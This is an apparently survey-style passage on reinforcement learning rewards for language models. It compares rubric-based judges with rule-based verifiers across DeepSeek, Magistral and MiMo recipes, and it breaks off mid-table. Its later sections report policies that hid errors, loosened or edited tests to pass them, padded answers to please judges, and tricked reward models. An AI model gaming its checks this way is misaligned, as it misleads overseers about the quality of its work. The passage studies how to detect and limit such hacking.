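A program can check only one of the four criteria in the example. The other three need a language model that understands the text, but each is much narrower than "How good is this advice?" A person can count the symptoms the response names, so if the judge miscounts them, the mistake is factual, like a mistake by an answer-matching model.

Choosing the criteria is still a matter of opinion. Someone decided that the warning against aspirin should count four times as much as brevity, and that sympathy for a worried parent shouldn't count at all. Developers often leave this decision to a language model too. Bhattarai and colleagues had one write rubrics for about 100,000 questions, and Yu and colleagues had several models propose criteria, then merged the proposals. In such recipes, a model still sets the standard, but it does so before RL begins,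 when people can inspect the criteria.

Splitting the judgement into parts can also reduce random error. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total error shrinks by a factor of W² / (w_1² + … + w_M²), where w_j is the weight of criterion *j* and W is the sum of the weights. For weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the factor is 100/30, or about 3.3. With four equal weights, it would be 4. But errors in the same direction don't cancel out. For example, a judge biased towards medical jargon may score every criterion too high.

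### DeepSeek-V3.2 trains with rules and rubrics together

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adopted prompt-specific rubrics for general tasks, where a generative reward model uses them to score each response. For reasoning and agent tasks, it kept a rule-based outcome reward, along with a length penalty and a language-consistency reward.

All these tasks share a single RL stage lasting thousands of steps, whereas DeepSeek-R1 used preference rewards only in its last 400 steps. DeepSeek-AI says the merged stage balances the model's abilities and avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks erodes skills learned in an earlier stage. In describing the stage, it doesn't say whether rubrics were harder to exploit than R1's helpfulness reward model.

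The change may be smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of post-training that R1 could be trained on preference rewards only after earlier stages had made its reasoning solid. DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning was also well developed before the merged stage. DeepSeek-AI first used RL to train separate specialists in mathematics, programming, logic and three kinds of agent work, and also covered writing and general question answering. The specialists then produced training data for the final model. Models trained on that data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and later RL closed the gap.

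DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the balance between rule-based and rubric rewards depends on the scale of the rubric scores as well as the share of general prompts. The description of the merged stage doesn't include either the scale or the share.

DeepSeek-AI also used rubrics for some agent tasks. Search makes up 50,275 of about 85,000 agent tasks, and many of the search questions have answers that DeepSeek-AI checked in advance. It added requests from its existing helpfulness data, selecting those where a search tool improved the response. The generative reward model scored responses with rubrics covering several aspects of quality. DeepSeek-AI wanted the policy to learn practical helpfulness as well as factual reliability.

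Other agent prompts have detailed criteria that a program can check. In one example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels, restaurants or attractions. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. A model wrote each task like this with a solution and a Python function to check it, and revised them until the solution passed. DeepSeek-AI kept the 4,417 tasks that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts.

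The program can check the budget but not whether the trip would be enjoyable. A looser request for "a relaxing three days near Hangzhou" would need a judge, so whether travel planning counts as verifiable depends partly on how developers word the prompts.

DeepSeek-AI also trained a variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data alone. It scores 96.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 93.1 for the standard model, and 85.7 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 82.4. DeepSeek-AI also relaxed the length penalty for Speciale, whose AIME responses averaged 23,000 tokens instead of 16,000. The extra reasoning could explain the whole difference, so the scores don't show whether training on general tasks weakened the standard model's reasoning. They also don't show what the general tasks added, because the comparison includes no chat benchmarks.

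### DeepSeek-V4 also trains the judge with RL

*DeepSeek-V4*, released in April 2026, still splits grading between rules and rubrics in the same way. The policy now judges its own answers, as Kimi K2 did, and DeepSeek-AI uses RL to improve both its judging and its answers.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy's reasoning ability carries over into its judgments and makes the scores highly robust. DeepSeek-AI also says that this approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, whereas a numerical reward model needs many. These claims are plausible, since extra computation can improve a judge's verdicts. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, voting helped most on RewardBench's reasoning comparisons, where it raised accuracy from 84.3 to 89.2, and left the score on ordinary chat at 96.9. But DeepSeek-AI's description of the new judge gives no accuracy figures and doesn't compare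 it with a numerical reward model.

When the policy and the judge share one network, an update that makes the policy write in a certain style could also make the judge score that style higher. Scores would then rise without any improvement in the responses.

RLR³ provides some outside evidence on training a judge. Yu and colleagues measured how often their judge handled a criterion correctly, using the combined verdicts of several frontier models as the standard. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent before training, 94.3 per cent after SFT and 95.0 per cent after RL, so training mattered much more than the choice between SFT and RL. They trained the judge as a separate model before training the policy, so the experiment doesn't test DeepSeek-AI's idea of training both together.

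DeepSeek-V4's rule-based and rubric rewards no longer meet in one RL stage, because DeepSeek-AI uses them only to train the specialists that teach the final model. As with the smaller Qwen3 models, the student learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on its own responses. The loss is

w_1 × KL(student ‖ teacher 1) + … + w_N × KL(student ‖ teacher N)

where each KL term measures how far the student is from one teacher, and the weights reflect each teacher's importance.

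DeepSeek-AI says this avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed RL. Months earlier, it had recommended mixed RL for DeepSeek-V3.2 as a way to avoid forgetting. Both claims can be true because they compare mixed RL with different alternatives, but neither shows what rubrics contributed.

### Does a rubric reward improve the policy?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of giving each prompt its own grading criteria. Bhattarai and colleagues describe it as extending RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to tasks that programs can't check. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it as a baseline for their own method, so its results can be compared with those from answer checks alone.

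| Rubric method | Policy | Training data | Baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards, run by Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics problems | DAPO, with answer checks | 1.7 on average over six mathematics benchmarks |
| Rubrics as Rewards, run by Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Mathematics problems | DAPO, with answer checks | 0.75 on the same average |
| Rubric-Grounded RL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 100,000 questions from scientific documents | The same model before RL | 0.9 to 8.7 on four reasoning benchmarks |
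| RLR³ | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Three sets of questions about images | RLVR on the same three sources | 0.8 to 1.7 on average over 15 visual benchmarks |

Nearly all of these benchmarks have known answers, so the experiments test whether rubrics help with reasoning. DeepSeek-AI, however, uses rubrics mainly for general tasks such as writing and advice.

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the rubrics for their own method. They had it solve each problem several times, sorted the solutions by whether the answer was correct, and asked it to list what separated the good solutions from the bad. This produced rubrics for about 16,000 problems. The criteria encourage sound practice, penalise known errors or reward unusual insight. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI.

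The measured gain from Rubrics as Rewards depends heavily on the baseline. The method raised the 8B model's average to 69.0, which is 10.4 points above ordinary GRPO but only 1.7 above DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that still checks only answers. Another rubric method, RGR-GRPO, scored 63.2, below DAPO. When Xie and colleagues kept only the criteria for known errors, the score for Rubrics as Rewards fell to about 67.7, almost eliminating its lead over DAPO.

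They argue that these methods waste much of the detail in a rubric by merging the marks into one score for the whole response. In a sample of the 8B model's solutions, a judge found that 18.2 per cent of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and that 49.9 per cent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. A single score, whether it comes from a rubric or an ordinary verifier, rewards or penalises all the steps in a solution alike.

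Their alternative links each criterion to a step and rewards or penalises only the tokens in that step. It raised the average to 72.5 for the 8B model and 75.8 for the 32B model, a larger gain at both sizes than Rubrics as Rewards achieved over DAPO. Xie and colleagues also blame the single score for a form of reward hacking in which the policy keeps correcting itself.

The ablations show that the normalisation matters too. The 8B model's average fell from 72.5 to 56.8 when each step's marks were not compared across rollouts. Merging the rubric and answer rewards before normalising them lowered it only to 72.1.

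### Rubrics from scientific documents

Bhattarai and colleagues tested a different use of rubrics, in which the judge has information that the policy lacks. GPT-OSS-120B turned documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information into questions, each with a source passage and five to ten weighted criteria. The policy answered from the question alone, while GPT-OSS-20B graded its response using the passage and the rubric. Each training step used 64 questions with 32 responses each, which required 2,048 calls to the judge.

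On new questions of the same kind, the model earned 26.1 per cent of the available marks before training, 41.8 per cent after SFT on answers from the same documents, and 71.7 per cent after RL. The same model supplied the rewards and judged this test. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out reward hacking, and they have not measured how well the judge agrees with people or with other judges.

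The outside benchmarks don't depend on that judge. Accuracy rose from 84.5 to 85.4 on GSM8K and from 50.1 to 52.9 on MATH. The gains on GPQA's science questions were much larger, from 25.2 to 33.9 on the main set and from 24.2 to 32.3 on its Diamond subset. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that training on scientific rubrics teaches habits that help with such questions.

But GPQA questions have four options, so the untrained model was doing no better than guessing. Some of the gain could come from learning to finish with a clear choice. Bhattarai and colleagues don't give the SFT model's scores on these benchmarks or compare the rubric with a simpler reward, such as one overall mark from the same judge. The results come from a single training run and show that it improved the model, but not that the separate criteria were responsible.

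### Sending each criterion to a program or a judge

RLR³ divides grading between verifiers and judges within a single prompt. For a question about a chart, one criterion might be the correct value and another a sound explanation of the trend. A language model extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the stored answer. The same language model judges the explanation, giving no, half or full credit. In the training data, prompts had about three criteria on average, and programs checked 61 per cent of the criteria.

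Yu and colleagues count a criterion as checkable only if the program compares a value stated in the response, such as a time or a position in the image. Developers may not ask the language model whether a description is correct and then have a program check that it answered "true", because the judgment would still come from the model.

They also withhold the image from the language model, because it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that doesn't contain that answer. When the model extracts a value, they withhold the correct one, because the model might copy it.

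Before adding the marks, RLR³ also stretches the differences between responses on each criterion. If similarity scores for transcribed text range from 0.90 to 0.99, stretching them to run from 0.5 to 1 increases the better transcription's advantage. A gate then sets the reward to 0 if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Together, these rules can be harsh when scores are on a continuous scale, because a response slightly below the best in its group on two essential criteria gets a reward of 0, even if both of its original scores were above 0.9.

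Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with RLVR on three training sets. The model's average over the 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training:

| Training set | RLVR | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

Most of the improvement came from RL with answer checks, and the rubrics added a little more each time. Yu and colleagues write that the margin was smaller on OpenMMR than on the other sets, but by their own scores it was the largest. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the scores may be slightly too high.

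This comparison tests rubrics more fairly than one with an untrained model, but it changes several things at once. RLR³ uses a language model to find the answer in the response, whereas RLVR as Yu and colleagues define it uses a fixed procedure. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading answers more accurately rather than from the extra criteria. Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit in mathematics when a model rechecked answers that a program had rejected.

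A separate test shows more directly what the programs contribute. Yu and colleagues constructed 1,000 flawed responses, including some that omit a final answer and some that try to trick the judge. They then measured how often the reward system gave credit that a response hadn't earned:

| Reward system | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Undeserved credit, no final answer | Undeserved credit, adversarial |
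|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Judge also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Judge sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Judge marks every criterion, with no program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Removing the programs appears harmless on ordinary responses and even raises accuracy slightly. The harm shows up only on responses like those a policy might learn to write during RL. Even with the programs and both restrictions, the system gave undeserved credit on nearly a fifth of the adversarial cases.

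## Which recipes used no judge in reinforcement learning?

Two recipes from the first half of 2025 used only rules to decide the reward, whereas RLR³ used programs to check about three in five criteria and a judge for the rest. In *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the French company Mistral AI trained its first reasoning models with RL on mathematics and programming problems alone. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi did the same for the 7-billion-parameter model in *MiMo* (2025). Neither recipe added preference rewards at the end of training, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

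### Magistral's four rewards

Mistral first checks the format of a response. The reasoning must be inside one pair of tags, and the answer must contain a boxed result for mathematics or a code block for programming. A response that breaks these rules gets 0 and no further grading. A response that follows them gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. Code counts as correct only if it passes all 20 randomly chosen tests.

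A response earns another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language, and loses up to 0.1 as it approaches the length limit. These values give the following totals:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, in the user's language, well under the length limit | 1.1 |
| Correct, in mixed languages, at the length limit | 0.9 |
| Wrong, in the user's language, well under the length limit | 0.2 |
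| Correct, but without a boxed answer | 0 |

Once a response has passed the format check, no combination of the smaller rewards can lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

The language check uses fastText, a small trained classifier. One of the four rewards therefore comes from a model, but that model only identifies the language and doesn't assess the quality of the text. Mistral removes formulas and code before running the classifier. Xiaomi also tried a language penalty and found that equations and code put English words into good Chinese responses. The penalty didn't fully stop language mixing, and it risked training the policy to answer everything in English.

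Mistral also found that GRPO gave similar scores and growth in response length whether it divided advantages by each group's standard deviation, by that of a larger batch, or not at all. This is less surprising than it would be in a recipe with a judge, because correctness accounts for most of Mistral's reward.

### Choosing problems that rules can score

Mistral could use rules to score every answer in Magistral's reinforcement learning because it discarded the problems that rules couldn't score. It started with about 699,000 mathematics problems and removed proofs, multi-part questions and other unsuitable items, which left 501,000. A difficulty filter then reduced these to 38,000.

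Mistral filtered the problems by difficulty in two passes. Mistral Large 2, an older general model, attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped those the model never solved or solved too easily. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems and had this stronger model attempt the whole original set, because filtering with the weaker model alone would have removed many hard problems as unsolvable.

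If most of the stronger model's answers agreed with each other but not with the stored answer, Mistral assumed the stored answer was wrong and removed the problem. ByteDance had sent similar disagreements to human experts. Mistral used the model's majority answer only to remove problems, never to reward responses.

Mistral ran known solutions on the tests for its 35,000 programming problems and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. When the solutions agreed but all failed a test, it changed the expected output to match theirs.

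### MiMo-7B's single reward

Xiaomi used only an accuracy reward, with no reward for format or length. The Math-Verify program compared mathematical answers with stored answers, and test cases scored the code.

For code, Xiaomi gave partial credit. It sorted each problem's tests into difficulty levels by how often solutions from several models passed them, and gave each level its own score. Mistral tried and rejected a simpler version that rewarded the fraction of tests passed. With this reward, Mistral discarded only a third as much data during training, but the score on LiveCodeBench ended 2 per cent lower. Mistral suspects that partial credit sometimes rewards solutions that are simply wrong.

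Xiaomi ran RL both from the base model, producing MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, and from a version that had gone through SFT on about 500,000 examples:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.4 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 32.9 |
| RL from base | 93.6 | 56.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| SFT | 93.0 | 58.7 | 44.3 | 52.3 |
| RL from SFT | 95.8 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 57.8 |

Training the base model with only an accuracy reward improved it about as much as training it on the SFT examples did. Some of that gain came from formatting rather than better mathematics. In the first steps, the policy mainly learned to put its answer where the program checks for it, which also explains why Xiaomi did not need a format reward.

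In the run that started from the base model, programming scores kept rising between steps 2,000 and 2,500 while mathematics scores fluctuated and fell. Xiaomi examined the outputs and concluded that the policy was exploiting the mathematics reward, which is easier to exploit than test cases. The run that started from the SFT model improved steadily in both subjects.

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

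Mistral found that training a 24-billion-parameter model on either mathematics or code alone improved its performance in both. Training on mathematics alone raised its LiveCodeBench score from 22.7 to 38.3, not far below the 42.7 it reached with code alone. Training on code alone raised its AIME 2024 accuracy from 32.2 to 49.7 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for mathematics alone.

The evidence on more general abilities is thinner:

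| Model | Test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium | GPQA, science questions | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Magistral Medium | IFEval, Mistral's corrected version | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Magistral Medium | Function calling, private benchmark | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| MiMo-7B, 500,000 SFT examples | AlignBench, general dialogue | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| MiMo-7B, 6 million SFT examples | AlignBench, general dialogue | 7.1 | 7.4 |

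Magistral Medium improved at science without training on it, and its instruction following and function calling hardly changed. It also got better at questions about images, although all its RL data was text. Mistral reports a 12 per cent gain, to 52.1, on one version of MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images. The largest improvements were on scientific questions that require reasoning in words.

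In a side experiment, Mistral trained Mistral Medium 3 on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, then applied RL. Accuracy rose by more than 12 points on AIME 2025 but fell from 72.9 to 71.0 on GPQA Diamond.

AlignBench is the only test in the table that covers open-ended dialogue, and GPT-4.1 judges it. RL raised the score slightly for both versions of MiMo-7B, so training on mathematics and code did not visibly harm dialogue. But adding SFT examples raised the score by 0.4 before any RL, more than RL added to either version. The later version was also tested with a longer context, which may have raised its score.

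After RL, MiMo-7B was weak at following instructions, scoring 61.0 on IFEval compared with 84.3 for GPT-4o. *MiMo* gives no IFEval score for the SFT model, so the effect of RL on this ability is unknown.

Mistral reports no results on writing, open conversation or safety, and Xiaomi's benchmarks for MiMo-7B include no safety test. For these tasks, both recipes relied mostly on what their models had learned before RL.

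### Inherited judgement

A recipe without a judge in RL can still depend on earlier judgements of quality. These are the places where they could have entered:

| Model | Starting point for RL | Earlier data and filters |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium | Mistral Medium 3 Instruct | Models filter problems by difficulty and agreement with the stored answer |
| Magistral Small | Mistral Small 3 Instruct, after SFT | Responses from Magistral Medium, plus 10 per cent general instruction data |
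| MiMo-7B-RL | Base model, after SFT | Distilled responses; a language model removes proofs and multiple-choice problems |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Base model | The same problem filters, without SFT |

These routes differ in importance. A starting checkpoint or a set of example responses can teach the policy how to comfort a user or refuse a dangerous request, whereas using a model to remove proofs from a set of mathematics problems only changes which problems the policy practises on.

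A model with "Instruct" in its name has already been trained to follow instructions, often with preference data. *Magistral* doesn't describe that training for Mistral Medium 3, so readers can't tell whether it used a judge. The model scored 86.8 on Mistral's version of IFEval before RL. RL only had to preserve this ability, and Mistral did that without a KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point.

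Mistral took a further precaution with Magistral Small. It mixed general instruction data into the SFT stage specifically to preserve abilities other than reasoning.

MiMo-7B-RL got its general abilities through distillation, as the smaller Qwen3 models did. Its SFT examples came from other models, which Xiaomi doesn't name. If those models were trained on human preferences, MiMo-7B would have learned some of the resulting behavior from their responses, even though no judge scored its rollouts.

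MiMo-7B-RL-Zero comes closest to avoiding inherited judgement, but Xiaomi reports only its mathematics and programming scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained in a similar way, was weak at chat. There is good evidence that a policy can learn mathematics and programming from rule-based rewards alone, but the evidence that such rewards are enough for a general assistant comes from models that had already learned to be general assistants before this training.

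### Xiaomi's later models added judges

Xiaomi used only rule-based rewards for MiMo-7B, but within weeks the *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) described RL from human feedback and a mixed RL stage alongside verifiable rewards, for a model that also handles images. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) used rule-based rewards alone again, for RL tasks that were multiple-choice visual reasoning and locating things in images. Xiaomi's choice of rewards seems to depend more on the tasks than on the date.

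The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a general assistant whose reinforcement learning uses judges widely. Programs and a language model together check answers against references. A judge scores helpfulness and safety using detailed rubrics and reference answers. Xiaomi says these rewards are meant to align the model's answers in open conversation. A third model uses videos of the web pages that the policy builds to score how they look and whether they work.

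The scores don't show that the rubrics achieved this. Xiaomi trained several specialist models, then had one student model learn from them. For both parts of the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, Xiaomi lists the student before that final stage as the best teacher, so no specialist trained with RL did better. After the final stage, the student's score rose from 50.0 to 54.1 on hard prompts but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing.

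*MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) has models grade code that has already passed its tests. Xiaomi's reason is that a pass or fail result can't separate a clean solution from a clumsy one. For some of the easier tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result (0 or 1) by a judge's scores for the solution and for how the agent worked. For the other coding tasks, a grader ranks the passing solutions in each group and shifts some of the advantage towards the better ones.

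Suppose two of four solutions pass, so their advantages before grading are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the grader gives the passing solutions quality factors of, say, 1 and 0.5, their advantages become 0.67 and 0.33, while the failed solutions keep theirs. The grader can't make a failed solution score above a passing one, but it can reset a passing solution's reward to 0 if it confirms that the agent copied a leaked answer.

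To compare this ranking with rewards from tests alone, Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash on code both ways, a rare direct test of what a judge adds to a verifier. With the grader, the pass rate kept improving through step 52. Without it, the number of turns and the length of responses grew quickly, more attempts hit the length limit, and the gains in pass rate became hard to sustain. Separate audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to get past the tests, while those trained with it wrote smaller patches that were easier to maintain.

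The comparison may overstate the grader's benefit to the finished model. It averaged the loss over tokens, while the main run averaged it over prompts, which Xiaomi chose to stop responses from growing too fast. The grader might therefore have had less excess length to correct in the main run. The main run's batches were also about twelve times as large. Grading took 12.7 per cent of that run's RL cost for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

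Xiaomi still avoids judges where it finds them unreliable. In cybersecurity tasks, the agent must trigger a particular bug. A language model gave different verdicts on the same attempt, so a program checks the type and location of the crash instead. For open-ended tasks where a reliable reward is hard to design, Xiaomi skips RL and trains teacher models by supervised fine-tuning on synthetic demonstrations. The final model then learns from these teachers.

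### Human demonstrations in place of a judge

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, look for another way to reward what a verifier misses. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the policy's responses from a set of demonstrations. The reward is

R = V × D

where V is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's probability that the response is a demonstration. Because the discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, it can learn to spot new habits as they appear.

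Suppose 10 per cent of human stories are ominous, but half of the policy's are. A perfect discriminator that sees only the tone, and is shown equal numbers of human and policy stories, would give an ominous story a D of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.17. It would give any other story 0.90/(0.90 + 0.50), or about 0.64. The policy then gets more reward by writing fewer ominous stories, until its share of them matches the human share.

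They tested the method on three tasks, with policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Task | V comes from | Demonstrations come from | Result before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Unit tests | People | Accuracy 50% → 65% |
| Writing stories | A judge model | People | Win rate against human stories 2% → 22% |
| Arithmetic with editable tests | The tests, which the policy can change | OpenAI's o4-mini | True accuracy 20% → 60% |

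Only the bug-fixing task combines an automatic check with human demonstrations. Ordinary RL with unit tests reached accuracy similar to that of training with the discriminator, but its policy learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. The policy trained with the discriminator made small edits, much like those in the human fixes. This is good evidence that a verifiable reward can damage a quality it doesn't measure, and that examples of human work can protect that quality without a judge. However, edit size is only one part of good code, and the discriminator is a learned model, so its reward isn't fully verifiable.

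In the story task, the "verifiable" reward V is not really verifiable, because it depends on whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite prefers the policy's story to a human one. The result shows that demonstrations can limit a judge's influence but not replace the judge. When trained with the judge alone, the policy won slightly more comparisons, but over half its stories were ominous and about 30 per cent were overwritten. GPT-5.5 assigned those labels and decided the final comparisons.

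In the arithmetic task, the policy could earn the reward by editing the test file, and a tenth of the demonstrations showed this. With ordinary RL after SFT, the policy ended up cheating in more than 96 per cent of cases, even with a KL penalty, compared with 1 per cent for the new method. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator classified it as coming from the policy and gave it a lower reward.

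They also trained policies on the discriminator's reward alone. Bug-fixing accuracy didn't improve, and the win rate for stories rose only marginally.

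## What do experiments show about exploiting judged rewards?

DeepSeek-AI limited R1's preference rewards to 400 training steps to avoid reward hacking, but for evidence it compared a helpfulness reward with programming scores. Several studies from 2026 instead measure the same quality twice, once with the judge that supplies the reward and once with a separate judge. They test rubric rewards on medical advice, science questions and other tasks that programs can't check.

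### How the experiments work

In the standard design, experimenters train a policy against a judge that takes little compute to run, and save checkpoints. A stronger judge, not used in training, then scores responses from each checkpoint. If the policy is improving, both scores should rise. If it is only learning to raise the training judge's score, that score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score levels off or falls.

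The size of the gap alone is weak evidence of exploitation. A judge that scores every response ten points too high creates a gap from the first step, but this can't make the stronger judge's score fall later. A bias whose effect changes during training could, for example if the stronger judge penalizes long answers. Its score may then fall as responses grow, even if readers would welcome the extra detail.

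This pattern was known before rubric rewards became common. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with measuring it for learned reward models in 2023. In their experiments, the "gold" reward, a stand-in for true quality, rose and then declined as training continued. One common remedy, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), is to combine several reward models so that the policy can't rely on the errors of one.

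A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant a known bias in the judge. Because they know what the exploit will look like, they can identify when it begins.

### Weak judges give credit for missing content

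In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies formed a separate panel.

Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

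The starting level of 39 per cent isn't all exploitation, because a judge that makes random errors will credit some new criteria at every check even if the policy hasn't changed. The share can also rise without more exploitation if real improvements become rarer while the random errors continue. But scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the team's interpretation. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

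The wrongly credited criteria fall into three groups of similar size. Applied to the earlier question about a child's fever, they would look like this:

| Judge's error | Share of cases | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The rubric asks for two warning symptoms and the response names one |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The rubric asks why aspirin is unsafe and the response only says to avoid it |
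| Accepts a related point | 29.4% | The rubric asks for the right dose of paracetamol and the response discusses fever medicines in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy mostly produced more text that came close to meeting a criterion, rather than discovering new tricks.

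The training judge's score could not be used to decide when to stop training, since it peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues propose an alternative to the panel that takes fewer resources. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how likely the policy is to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did.

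### Dropping criteria at random

In a similar experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on rewards from GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent judge. They tested on questions not used in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the independent score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the independent score fell by 21.5 points from its peak within 600 steps.

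Late in training, the policy filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists. These added little content but satisfied general criteria that appear in many rubrics, such as "well-organized". Every science response from this stage reached the length limit.

The proposed remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. A neat layout earns no reward on steps where the organisation criterion is dropped.

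Randomly dropping criteria does not change which responses score higher on average, but it makes the training signal noisier for a response that depends on one criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method helps, not as an established mechanism.

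These are the independent judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the average gap between the judges in the last column:

| Domain and reward | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | Gap, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

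Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the policy lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, about three-quarters of what it lost without dropout. The gap between the judges narrowed by about a fifth in science and hardly at all in medicine.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The best checkpoint trained with the full science rubric scored 67.5, ten points above the later average with dropout. However, finding that checkpoint requires an independent judge, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout needs no extra judge calls, so it may be useful mainly for making the stopping point less critical.

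Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts produced a medical score of 27.0 late in training, below the 28.2 from ordinary training. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences in medicine could be chance.

### When the rubric rewards the wrong answer

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't.

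On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted material. The policy could therefore gain more by adding material than by checking what it had already written.

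*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes reward exploitation to the way marks are added up as well as to the criteria themselves. In the main experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with a Doubao model as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored each policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well responses meet the detailed rubric for each question. Appropriateness uses separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

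Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy wrote a 10,900-character response that failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the response not bury the referral in verbose text.

The team could predict this from the reward before training. Adding the name of a relevant item, with no analysis, raised a response's reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all.

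They then tried several changes to the reward and training, with three runs for each:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
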